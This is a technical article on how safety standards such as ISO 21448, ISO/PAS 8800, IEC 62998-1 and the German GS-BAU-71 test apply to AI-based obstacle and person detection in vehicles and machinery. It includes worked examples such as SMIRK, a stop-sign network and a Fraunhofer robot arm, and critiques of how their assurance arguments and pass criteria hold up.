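Their complaint about ISO 21448 is that it tells makers of Level 3 systems to break down a vehicle-level risk limit into requirements for components, but remains vague about how. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a study from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, shows that an annex of ISO 21448 contains more than this suggests. One example takes the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers as the limit for needless automatic braking. The maker can then divide this limit by the probabilities of exposure, of losing control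 and of serious harm:

allowed rate of needless braking = accepted rate of harm / (p(exposure) × p(no control) × p(severe harm))

This is essentially the blocked-lane calculation. The annex also has examples for redundant channels and for splitting a failure into a trigger and a response, but these are separate and do not form a procedure for a whole car. The Darmstadt study also finds that none of the methods for reducing road tests is both fully worked out and broadly accepted, and that none can completely replace road testing. BMW's method also still needs a development fleet.

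Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already derived the AI component's performance requirements from the vehicle's risk limit. That assumption is reasonable for a document about components, and BMW follows ISO/PAS 8800 when it trains its networks. But it leaves a gap, because a developer who is told to reach a certain miss rate needs to know where the figure came from.

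### Faster roads, cities and end-to-end networks

The equations are the same at any speed, but the data used in them change. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 93 metres to stop from 130 km/h, compared with 20 metres from 60 km/h, so its sensors have to recognise obstacles much farther away. Crashes are also more severe, and stopping in the lane is more dangerous when the traffic behind is fast. BMW's example system avoids further difficulties by not operating in rain or at construction sites. According to heise, Mercedes had approval for a similar system at up to 95 km/h, so 60 km/h is not a general limit for Level 3. That approval does not show whether BMW's calculation would work at higher speeds.

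The vote may also become harder to use. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) discusses incomplete redundancy, in which each sensor supplies a different part of the necessary information. If only the radar and lidar can detect an obstacle at the required distance, a two-out-of-three vote has no spare channel, so both must work. The failure probability is then roughly p₁ + p₂ instead of a sum of products. With miss rates of one in 1,000, the failure probability rises from three in a million to two in 1,000.

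Cities are different because they have far more scenarios and braking is often not enough. At a junction, the car has to decide whether a cyclist will give way. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds that wrong driving decisions dominate the risk in its model, mainly because the car can make them even when its sensors work perfectly, though this result depends on the chosen failure rates. BMW's example treats the decision to brake as a simple program that works as specified, but a city version would need a failure model for much more complicated decisions. The city system that BMW will introduce in 2027 is only partially automated, as Padeanu reports in *BMW Is Bringing Partially Automated Driving To Cities* (2026).

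The method is least suited to end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. There may be no detection distance to measure and no separate channels whose miss rates engineers could multiply. Engineers can still simulate scenarios and measure how often the car crashes, but they lose the hundredfold saving and must again test the system as a black box. Gottschalk and colleagues mention using several networks that each process the data from all the sensors. This provides a second interpretation of the data, but all the networks still depend on the same sensors.

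An end-to-end network could still do the normal driving in a design like BMW's, with the three separate channels ready to intervene. Engineers could then calculate the risk from those channels as before. This works as long as emergency braking in the lane is an adequate response, which is usually true in a traffic jam but often not at a city junction.

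## What the AI-specific standards ask for instead

BMW's calculation sets a limit on how often a car may miss an obstacle, but somebody still has to show that the trained networks stay within it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) lets each project team choose its evidence but requires the team to defend that choice in an assurance argument.

An assurance argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. For example, the claim that a network detects pedestrians well enough for a particular car holds only if the performance requirement is strict enough, the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive, the network meets the requirement on those images, and it still does so when running in the car. Teams often draw such claims as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a set of symbols for goals, reasoning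 steps and evidence.

This makes the assessor's job harder. Two teams with similar networks may offer quite different evidence, and the assessor has to judge whether each team's reasons are good.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that is outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a program that tunes an engine and doesn't need to understand the car's surroundings. The specification leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so the AI team starts from requirements that somebody else has derived, an assumption Werling and colleagues object to.

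### The life cycle and its documents

The table follows the order of ISO/PAS 8800. The first four rows give the products that Hawkins lists, and the last three describe the results of each activity.

| Step | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety requirements | Turns vehicle requirements into requirements for the AI system | Definition of the possible inputs, AI safety requirements, list of known insufficiencies |
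| Design | Chooses the type of model, the architecture and protective measures | Architecture, development process, finished component |
| Data | Plans, collects, checks and maintains the datasets | Dataset life cycle, dataset requirements, evidence from each phase and from safety analyses |
| Verification and validation | Tests the component alone, then the whole AI system, then the system in the vehicle | Verification report, integrated AI system, validation report |
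| Safety analysis | Looks for the causes and effects of errors | Root causes and countermeasures |
| Operation | Collects field data and evaluates new risks | Updated assurance argument |
| Retraining | Trains, validates and approves a new version | New version with its own evidence |

The list of known insufficiencies has no close equivalent in ordinary software development, where programmers correct the errors they know about. If a network meets its requirements only for some inputs, the AI team must report this to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system. Skoglund and colleagues suggest that those engineers can then restrict the operating conditions or add a different type of sensor. For example, a network that works poorly in thick fog may still be acceptable if the car's self-driving mode is disabled in those conditions.

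The data step treats a dataset much like a safety component. The team must analyse what could be missing or wrong in the data and how that could violate a safety requirement, and must link every dataset requirement to an AI safety requirement. Engineers can then trace "detect pedestrians in the rain" to a requirement for images of pedestrians in the rain, even though they cannot trace it to particular weights.

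Verification checks whether the AI system meets its requirements, while validation checks whether it does what it needs to do in the vehicle. Each test case needs a pass criterion, such as a score on a set of images. Skoglund and colleagues list further methods, such as adding noise to the inputs or using the network's mathematics to search for inputs it gets wrong. In cross-validation, developers train the network several times on different parts of the data and check whether the results stay similar.

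After release, the team has to re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically. In the battery system that Skoglund and colleagues analysed, for example, the network's training data cover only the conditions present during recording. Batteries behave differently as they age, so the maker has to check whether the assumptions behind the training data still hold in older cars. If they don't, the maker may have to retrain, revalidate and reapprove the network before sending it to customers.

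### From a root cause to a missed pedestrian

ISO bases its safety requirements and countermeasures on a causal model of how AI systems go wrong. The model follows a chain of cause and effect, sorts root causes into classes and classifies errors by their effect on safety. For a functional insufficiency, the chain might look like this:

| Link in the chain | Example | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
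| Root cause | The training images show hardly any umbrellas | Check the dataset for common objects that hide people |
| Insufficiency | The network needs to see a head and shoulders | Retrain it with more varied images |
| Triggering condition | It starts to rain | Switch the function off in rain |
| AI error | The network misses a person in ten successive images | Compare its output with the radar |
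| Effect on the car | The car does not brake | Warn the driver early |

According to Skoglund and colleagues, a team that finds an error first assesses how dangerous it is, then looks for the root cause, and finally defines measures to prevent, detect or control the error. Not every error matters. For example, if the network misses a person in one image but finds the same person in the next, the car loses only a fraction of a second. The root cause may lie in the requirements, the data or the model's design.

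Proving the chain is harder than drawing it. If the network improves after retraining with more examples of umbrellas, that doesn't show umbrellas were the only problem.

### A stop sign, from requirement to data

An assurance argument needs both quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning, and ISO discusses the role of each. A target might be that the network finds a stop sign in 95 per cent of images. The team also has to argue that 95 per cent is enough and that the images resemble real traffic, because counting images can't show either. In an example published by the British standards body BSI, Hawkins follows a road-sign network from the targets to the reasoning.

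The example starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this number and the number of signs along the way, engineers can work out how often the car may miss any one sign. They then consider how many images the car takes of each sign and how much distance it needs to stop. The result is three requirements:

- Within 80 metres, the network must find stop signs on the car's path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of images.
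- Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none in more than 99 per cent of images.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins doesn't give the permitted number of misses, so readers cannot check whether 95 per cent is strict enough. As with the taxiway signs, a network could also meet the first requirement and still miss one sign in 20 in every image. At 30 images a second, the second requirement would allow the network to report a nonexistent sign about every three seconds, so the rest of the system must ignore isolated detections.

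Machine learning engineers usually work with other measures, so the next step translates the three requirements into one score, the mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if the network's box overlaps the true box sufficiently. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

overlap = shared area / total area covered by both boxes

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of signs that the network finds. Lowering the detection threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over all sign types. The example requires at least 0.90 for stop signs.

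A single score cannot guarantee that a network meets three separate requirements. Suppose a network finds 92 per cent of the stop signs and never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, so its average precision is 0.92 and it passes. But it misses 8 per cent of the signs, and the first requirement allows only 5. Hawkins notes that the team must justify the threshold by showing that meeting it satisfies all three requirements. An assessor should check that justification closely.

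The network must also reach 0.90 across a range of conditions. The example has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can occur.

The dataset contains about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. If the images were divided equally among the types, about 1,200 would show stop signs, fewer than one for each combination. Some combinations cannot occur, but there are still gaps, and Hawkins reports that too few images show heavy rain. The team fills such gaps with artificial images, using a simple mathematical model for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checks random samples of the results.

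The remaining data requirements concern relevance, accuracy and balance. For example, people who mark the signs must draw the box around the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. Every sign in the data must also be a British one, because the car is meant for Britain. The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist on British roads. This does not supply the British signs that German roads lack, although another requirement calls for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations.

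People outside the development team then create the verification images, which include difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. If the car has to handle thicker fog, the AI team can ask the vehicle engineers to restrict it to lighter fog. Somebody also has to work out how many metres of visibility a setting of 0.5 corresponds to, so that the car can stop using the function when the fog is too thick.

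### SMIRK, a complete safety case in a simulator

The BSI example is an outline, and carmakers rarely publish their assurance arguments. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues therefore built a pedestrian braking system called SMIRK, described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), and published its code, images, test results and safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

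They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York with six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces one part of the safety argument, and together they yield 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) explain that AMLAS assumes the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the wider safety case to provide evidence for them. They also adapt the method to programs that learn by trial and error. These programs create their own data as they practise, so the team writes plans for training and testing instead of collecting fixed datasets.

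SMIRK's operating conditions are about as easy as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a person. If it detects one, a second network compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training images, and in that case the car does not brake.

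The team added the filter because the first network sometimes mistook simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids, for people. In its hazard analysis, it had judged that a driver could usually make up for a missed pedestrian but had no chance to counteract needless braking. These are the results on the verification images:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
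| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed people within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with more than one miss | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit for false detections. With the filter, it satisfies all four limits, and Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets its requirements. But the filter also raised the number of images with a missed person within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

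Over all distances, the filter added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were of one figure, a male construction worker. The verification set has more than 200,000 images but only three human figures, and the other two are a woman in business clothes and a child. The training images showed two men and a woman in office or casual clothes, so the filter probably rejected the construction worker because he looked different from them.

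The published counts imply that SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 9 per cent of the images within 50 metres, above the 7 per cent limit. The system still passes because the limit applies to the average of all three figures. Borg and colleagues checked the group they considered most difficult, but that group was children, for whom SMIRK met the limits comfortably.

The last row of the table has another problem. The written requirement is that 99 per cent of five-image runs have no more than one miss, so only 1 per cent may fail, but the test results use a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK with its filter failed 2.3 per cent of runs, which is within the limit used in the test results but above the written one. The difference may be an editing slip, but whether the claim is true depends on which limit applies.

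The 93 per cent figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then checked that SMIRK worked with it. Nobody derived it from an acceptable number of accidents, so meeting it doesn't show that the risk is low.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. One ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and hardly slowed before the impact. The team also repeated the 25 scenarios successfully with small random changes. By the 3/n bound, 50 runs without a missed pedestrian would support the claim that the miss rate is at most 6 per cent only if the runs were a random sample of real driving.

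A simulator contains only what somebody puts in it. A real road has bins, signs, dogs and shadows that a network might mistake for people, while SMIRK's simulated world has five geometric shapes. Borg and colleagues identify this as a particular weakness of simulated data. SMIRK does show that people other than the inventors of AMLAS can use it to build a complete safety case, and that even a tiny set of operating conditions leads to a large safety case.

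### When a convincing argument is wrong

An assurance argument can persuade its readers without being true. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at the self-driving company Wayve, points out that GSN shows how an argument is organised but does not check its content. Some teams draw the diagram only after they have made their decisions. People who want to release a product are also prone to confirmation bias and tend to notice evidence that it is safe. SMIRK's developers had no product to sell and published everything, but an average in their argument still obscured a weakness.

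One remedy is independent review. ISO 26262 requires it for the whole system at ASIL C and D, and in the BSI example people outside the development team prepare the verification data. SMIRK had two formal document inspections, but all the reviewers came from organisations involved in the project. Outsiders can find the problem with the construction worker because the detailed counts are public. An assessor given only the diagram and the summary would see a miss rate of 3.2 per cent, below the limit of 7 per cent, and would have no reason to object.

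Independent reviewers therefore need the raw results, but companies may not want to share them widely. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

Teams can also look for reasons their own argument might be wrong. In Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, a team writes down counter-arguments, called defeaters, and either refutes each one or openly accepts it as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, a defeater might be "the filter rejects people whose clothes differ from those in the training images". The SMIRK team could have tested this in an afternoon with the images it already had.

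This works only for objections that somebody thinks of. Chen and colleagues try to make the search more systematic by dividing development and operation into 15 stages and examining six factors in each: people, tools, methods, materials, measurements and the organisation's environment. This gives 90 places to look for missing claims and possible defeaters. Someone using the list is less likely to forget the training data, but could still fail to ask about construction workers. Chen and colleagues count confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

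Field data do not depend on how well the team argues, and they can expose a wrong assumption long before there are enough accidents to calculate a rate. Suppose the argument assumes that one pedestrian in 1,000 wears work clothes, but the true figure is one in 50. Among 10,000 pedestrians recorded by customers' cars, the maker would expect 10 in work clothes and find about 200. By then, however, the cars are already on public roads. The maker will also make this comparison only if somebody wrote the assumption down, which is a good reason to require a written argument even though writing one does not prove its claims.

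AMLAS is of limited help at this stage because, as Chen and colleagues note, it focuses on development and does not fully cover systems that keep learning while in use.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles. For other industries, including machinery, the closest counterpart is the 2024 technical report by ISO/IEC, known as ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts uses of AI in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI does:

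| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a factory machine |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides whether the machine stops for a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A network looks for signs of a failing sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety-related system | A program suggests tests for the safety controller |
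| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network plans routes, and a scanner stops the machine |
| D | Outside the safety function and separate enough not to affect it | A network counts finished products |

Levels B1 and B2 differ in whether the function developed with AI can make decisions automatically. Route planning belongs in level C because a bad route can bring the machine close to people more often, so the scanner has to work more often.

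The technology class describes how well existing safety standards fit the AI. In Class I, developers can follow the standards directly. In Class II, they cannot follow the standards completely, but can find other methods that give the AI the properties it needs. In Class III, they cannot identify suitable properties and methods. ISO/IEC combines the class and the usage level in a qualitative overview of relative risk.

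The car that brakes for pedestrians and the machine that stops for people are both at level A1, because their networks take part in the decision to stop. A small decision tree could be in Class I, but an image-recognition network is in Class II at best, and whether it qualifies depends on the evidence the application needs. Available methods may be enough for a slow machine that needs only a low PL but fall far short of what PL e requires. If the machine's builder adds a safety scanner that provides all the protection, the network moves to level C.

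Where developers cannot show directly that they meet an existing standard, ISO/IEC suggests examining three stages separately: collecting the data, learning from them and producing outputs in use. As in ISO/PAS 8800, the team has to choose which properties matter at each stage and defend its choice. It also sets criteria for accepting the result. For the machine's camera, the team might require images from every part of the hall, similar results after repeated training, and a response within a tenth of a second.

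### Standards still in preparation

ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into requirements in a multi-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and for AI as a development tool. Developers are meant to use it alongside the existing functional safety standards. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

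ISO/PAS 8800 is also set to become a multi-part document. On 10 February 2026, ISO registered proposals for Part 1, on definitions and concepts, and Part 2, on general requirements (ISO, 2026). Registration is the first formal step, so the 2024 version will probably remain in use for some time. ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, and IEC is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508.

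The technology is changing while committees are still working on the standards. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in cars and finds the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them. Its example hazard is delayed steering, which can happen if the model takes too long to answer. The paper also finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a system's behaviour fits human values. This issue is much more relevant to a model that helps decide how a car should drive than to one that detects pedestrians.

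## Person detection on machines: what is rated and what is tested

Committees are still working on rules for AI in machines, but machine builders can already buy cameras that help protect people. Some cameras measure distance, react to any object and have a PL rating. Others recognise people with a neural network, and their makers sell them as warning or assistance systems. As of late 2026, no trained person detector with a published PL or SIL appears to be on the market.

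### A depth camera with PL c

The German sensor maker SICK sells a camera that machine builders can use in a safety function. The operating manual, *safeVisionary2* (2024), lists it as PL c and SIL 1, with a PFH of 8 × 10⁻⁷. The camera sends out pulses of infrared light and calculates the distance to an object from the time the light takes to return. The builder defines a three-dimensional protective field, and the camera switches off its safety outputs when it detects an object there. SICK describes no neural network between the light pulse and the safety output.

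The camera stops the machine for a pallet as well as for a person, so nobody has to specify what a person looks like. It only has to detect an object of a certain size within a certain distance, such as a leg at up to 2 metres or a whole body at up to 4, which can be checked with a simple test object. A worker who crouches or wears unusual clothes is still an object in the field. According to SICK, the camera is unsuitable for outdoor use and does not detect transparent objects, and the field should begin no more than 20 centimetres above the floor so that the camera detects people lying down.

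The PFH is within the range for PL d, but a PL also depends on other requirements, and SICK claims only PL c. The slow factory machine from the earlier examples needs PLr d, so it could not rely on a single safeVisionary2. In its brochure *safeVisionary2* (2023), SICK offers PL d with two cameras, but only for keeping service robots from falling down stairs and similar drops.

### AI cameras sold as assistants

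SICK also makes an AI camera for outdoor machines, the Visionary AI-Assist. SICK's *Visionary A-Assist* (2025), a press release, describes a stereo camera with a range of up to 37 metres and a chip that distinguishes people from other objects. This reduces false alarms, such as warnings about heaps of earth, which may lead drivers to ignore the system. The release gives no PL or SIL. SICK's manual for the stereo camera inside the product lists use as a safety component as impermissible.

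The O3M AI from ifm, another German company, combines a network with time-of-flight distance measurement. According to IEN Europe's *AI Camera for Collision Warning in Industrial Environments*, it detects people up to 25 metres away, including people lying on the ground or wearing dark clothes. The article describes a collision warning system and does not mention a PL. A manual on ManualsHive for an O3M set, which may not be the AI version, warns that using the set for operator protection could cause death or serious injury.

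LUIS Technology, a company in Hamburg, comes closest to offering a rated detector. Its *World innovation* presents the LUIS SAFE EDGE AI as the first AI camera with safety features, including detection of a dirty lens, a safety processor and communication to ASIL B. That rating applies to sending the camera's messages to the vehicle, so if the network misses a person, the camera can meet the rating and still send a wrong result. According to the company's *The world's first safe AI camera*, the camera warns the driver, and LUIS Technology wants future versions to be able to intervene in braking. The company is also developing a functionally safe AI system with a maker of agricultural machinery.

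| Product | Network in the detection path | Published rating | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK safeVisionary2 | No | PL c, SIL 1 | Stopping machines indoors |
| SICK Visionary AI-Assist | Yes | No PL or SIL stated | Warning and assistance outdoors |
| ifm O3M AI | Yes | No PL or SIL stated | Collision warning |
| LUIS SAFE EDGE AI | Yes | ASIL B for communication only | Warning the driver |

Selling these cameras as assistants makes sense as long as a driver can react to the warning, but the makers also suggest uses that go further. SICK's *Innovation on the move* recommends AI-Assist for driverless vehicles such as forklifts, and builders can program it to stop a machine automatically. A driverless forklift would still need a rated sensor to protect people. ifm's *O3M372 Product presentation* says the O3M is allowed to replace the mandatory spotter, the person who guides a reversing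 driver. This is more worrying, because a system without a PL then takes over a job considered important enough to require a person.

### Standards for detecting people

ISO 13849 does not count a missed person as a failure. IEC 62998-1 addresses this gap for sensors that protect people. It defines detection capability as the ability to detect within the manufacturer's specified limits of use. If the sensor misses something within those limits, that counts as a loss of detection capability, even if no part has broken.

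IEC published the document as a technical specification in 2019 and is now turning it into a full standard. The vote on the draft closed on 1 May 2026. The draft limits how often environmental interference may cause a loss of detection when people need protection frequently. It also sets a minimum probability that the sensor's decision is correct. Its performance classes correspond to PLs and SILs. safeVisionary2 has class C under the 2019 specification.

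The older IEC 61496 series of standards mainly covers particular types of sensor that detect adults indoors by their shape and how much light they reflect. IEC 62998-1 also covers outdoor use, combinations of different sensors, and sensors that classify objects. It includes body measurements for children and notes that sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs and walking sticks.

What counts as detection capability depends largely on the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies. If a camera's limits include only people who stand or kneel, missing somebody who is lying down is not a loss of detection capability, and the machine's builder has to protect that person in another way. The manufacturer also has to show that the network detects people reliably within those limits, which again raises the problem of testing for very low failure rates.

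In 2021, ISO published ISO/TR 22100-5, a short technical report on machine learning in machinery. It explains how builders can include machine learning in a risk assessment if the application is designed to act within specific limits. It excludes applications designed to act beyond those limits with unpredictable effects, as well as AI in safety systems, such as safety-related sensors. A builder could therefore use the report for a network that plans a machine's routes, but not for one that decides whether the machine stops for a person.

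### The German test for person detection

Makers of AI cameras can have them independently tested even if the cameras have no PL rating. *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (GS-BAU-71, 2026) describes a test for cameras that distinguish people from objects by their shape and are used on construction and agricultural machines. It was issued by DGUV Test, the testing and certification body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, and has applied since 1 February 2026. Passing the test is a condition for a safety award from the construction industry's insurer.

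Cameras must also meet a more general set of rules, DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (GS-BAU-70, 2026). LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI® CAMERA* advertises a certificate under those rules for a trained detector, but such a certificate is not a PL.

For GS-BAU-71, testers park a machine on flat ground. The light must be between 50 lux (about a dim corridor) and 80,000 lux (close to full sunlight), and there must be no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. A test person between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall stands at positions ranging from about 1 metre from the machine to 10 metres from the sensor. At each position, the person wears everyday clothing, once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without.

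At the nearest positions, the person stands upright in each of three orientations: facing the camera, sideways and with their back to it. At the other positions, the testers randomly choose two of six postures, standing or kneeling as seen from the front, side or back. In another series, a pillar, board or similar object hides about a third of the person's body. The testers cover the sensor before each trial and then uncover it, so the camera cannot track the person from an easier position.

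The camera must detect the person and give a warning in every trial. Detection may take at most 300 milliseconds, but the testers can take the detection time from the maker's documentation and only check that they notice no delay. A machine reversing at 10 km/h covers 0.8 metres in 300 milliseconds, before the driver begins to react.

The testers also place a cylinder about the size of a small barrel at ten positions, with and without a high-visibility vest, and the camera must never report it as a person. This catches networks that have learned to recognise the vest instead of the person wearing it.

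| Series | Positions | Minimum trials | Trials if every posture counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in full view | 20 | 40 | 86 |
| Person partly hidden | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| All trials with a person | 30 | 60 | 206 |
| Cylinder | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The minimum number of trials includes two outfits at each position. The 86 trials in the last column cover 3 near positions with 3 postures each and 17 other positions with 2 postures each, all in both outfits. There are 120 trials if the testers use both vertical and horizontal covers at all ten positions, with three postures each. The testers also make spot checks under artificial light, with vests of other colours and with the sensor mounted high or low.

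### What a pass is worth

If the trials were a random sample of real encounters, the 3/n bound would apply. Sixty detections without a miss would then give 95 per cent confidence that the camera misses at most 5 per cent of people, and 206 would lower that limit to 1.5 per cent. A camera that misses one person in 100 would have about a 55 per cent chance of completing 60 such trials without a miss.

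The trials are not a random sample, because the rules determine the positions and postures. Some, such as those at the edge of the detection range or behind a board, are probably harder than everyday encounters, so a camera that passes may do better than 5 per cent in normal use. But nobody in the test crouches, bends over or lies on the ground, so a camera could pass every trial and still miss everyone who is lying down. The machine also does not move or shake during the test.

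On a machine that encounters a person once a minute, the camera could miss only one person in 60 million under the PL d limit. To show this, testers would need 180 million random encounters without a miss, three million times the minimum in GS-BAU-71. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, the camera would miss three people an hour.

DGUV Test does not claim that a pass establishes a PL. A warning system can be useful with a much higher miss rate. Suppose a driver overlooks one person in 1,000 and the camera misses 5 per cent of those. If the driver always reacts to the warning, one person in 20,000 goes unnoticed. The benefit is smaller if the driver and the camera tend to miss the same people, for example at dusk, or if the driver looks around less because of the camera.

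Software updates are a weak point of any such test. DGUV Test requires makers to identify the active software version. If a maker modifies parts of a tested product, DGUV Test tests only the differences. But after a maker retrains the network, the testers should repeat all the trials with people and the cylinder.

### Fraunhofer's robot arm

Some researchers have tried to develop a trained detector to meet a target PL. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes work at Fraunhofer IKS on a robot arm in a hall with people and driverless vehicles. The arm must stop for people but continue working when a vehicle passes, so a sensor that reacts to any object would stop it too often.

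The researchers assessed the risks under ISO 13849 and ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machine risks, and derived the requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. They set a target of PL b for the network, which means fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They found no complete method in the machine standards for developing AI, so they followed the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800.

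Three ceiling cameras film the area from different angles. The test set has 2,520 images in which people appear 7,532 times, and the network missed 1,897 of these appearances, or 25 per cent. The researchers included many difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or completely covered by clothing, so the miss rate in normal work is probably lower.

To reach PL b, they suggest combining successive images, so that the system misses a person only if the network misses that person in all of them. If the misses are independent, nine images are enough to bring the probability below 10⁻⁵:

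0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

However, this is a probability for one group of images, whereas the PL b limit is a rate per hour. If somebody approaches the arm once a minute, the system would miss people 60 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is too often even for PL a. Using twelve images would solve this problem and take only 0.4 seconds at 30 images a second.

Independence is a much bigger problem. Kurzidem and colleagues say their calculation requires it, and they show two cases that violate it: a person bending to tie a shoe and a person carrying a box that hides most of their body. Somebody who takes ten seconds to tie a shoe appears in 300 nearly identical images. With one encounter a minute, PL b allows at most one person in six million to remain undetected in every image.

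Combining images this way also increases false alarms, because one false detection is enough to stop the arm. If the network wrongly detects a person in 1 per cent of images, and these errors are independent, about 9 per cent of nine-image groups contain a false alarm.

To reduce misses, the researchers use several cameras for hidden people, suggest more varied training images for unusual clothing, and add conventional motion detection for unusual poses. Motion detection does not depend on training images, so it may well detect people the network misses. But it may also react to moving vehicles, which the arm is supposed to ignore, and it may miss a person who keeps still. The researchers leave evaluating these measures to the next round of development.

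### A student project at Chalmers

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) tried to apply ISO 13849 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a simpler task in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor thesis written at Chalmers University of Technology with the Swedish research institute RISE. Their camera identifies people at the gate of a fenced area that contains a rotating machine. If the network recognises an authorised person with at least 95 per cent confidence, the gate unlocks and the machine switches to a low-energy mode. Otherwise the gate stays locked.

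The students took 1,800 images. Most were of three people, and the rest formed an "unknown" class of backgrounds, objects and noise. Following ISO/PAS 8800, they recorded the origin of every image and wrote an assurance argument. Their best network, which used greyscale images, classified 97.6 per cent of the test images correctly, averaged over five training runs. An earlier version, also trained on greyscale images, had reached only 76 per cent. All the images came from the same controlled setting, so the students treat the system as a concept, not a product ready for certification.

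Overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety here, because the dangerous error is letting a stranger in. The network must assign every image to one of its classes, so it may classify a stranger as an authorised person with high confidence. The test set contained only about 30 images of the unknown class. Even with no errors on these, the false acceptance rate could be as high as 10 per cent under the 3/n bound, compared with the students' target of 1 per cent. The students also acknowledge that their images do not represent the variety of people who might come to the gate, such as visitors, contractors and children.

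The target is also too loose for the PL c they assigned to the function. They expect about ten attempts to enter per year. If all were by strangers, accepting 1 per cent would let in one stranger every ten years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which corresponds to PL a. For PL c, the network could accept at most one stranger in 380, and testers would need about 1,140 different strangers to show this. But the risk assessment in the thesis gives PLr d for an untrained person who reaches the moving machine. Testing for that would require about 3,400 strangers, which is still feasible because people use the gate so rarely.

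## What the law requires and what a certificate covers

Standards are voluntary, but products must comply with safety law to be sold legally. On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive. It explicitly covers machine learning, and makers of some safety components that use machine learning will need an outside assessor. The regulation does not apply to cars, which have their own approval law.

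### Who assesses a machine

Every machine sold in the EU must meet essential health and safety requirements, and conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that it does. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), most makers do this themselves by assessing the risks, writing the technical documentation and signing a declaration. For the riskier products, listed in two parts in Annex I, they may need a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has authorised for this work.

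| Product | Who assesses it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | The maker | Most machines, such as one that carries pallets |
| Annex I, Part B | The maker if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and the maker follows them, otherwise a notified body | Portable chainsaws for wood, protective devices that detect people |
| Annex I, Part A | Always a notified body | Vehicle lifts, some safety components with machine learning |

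A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a product built to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

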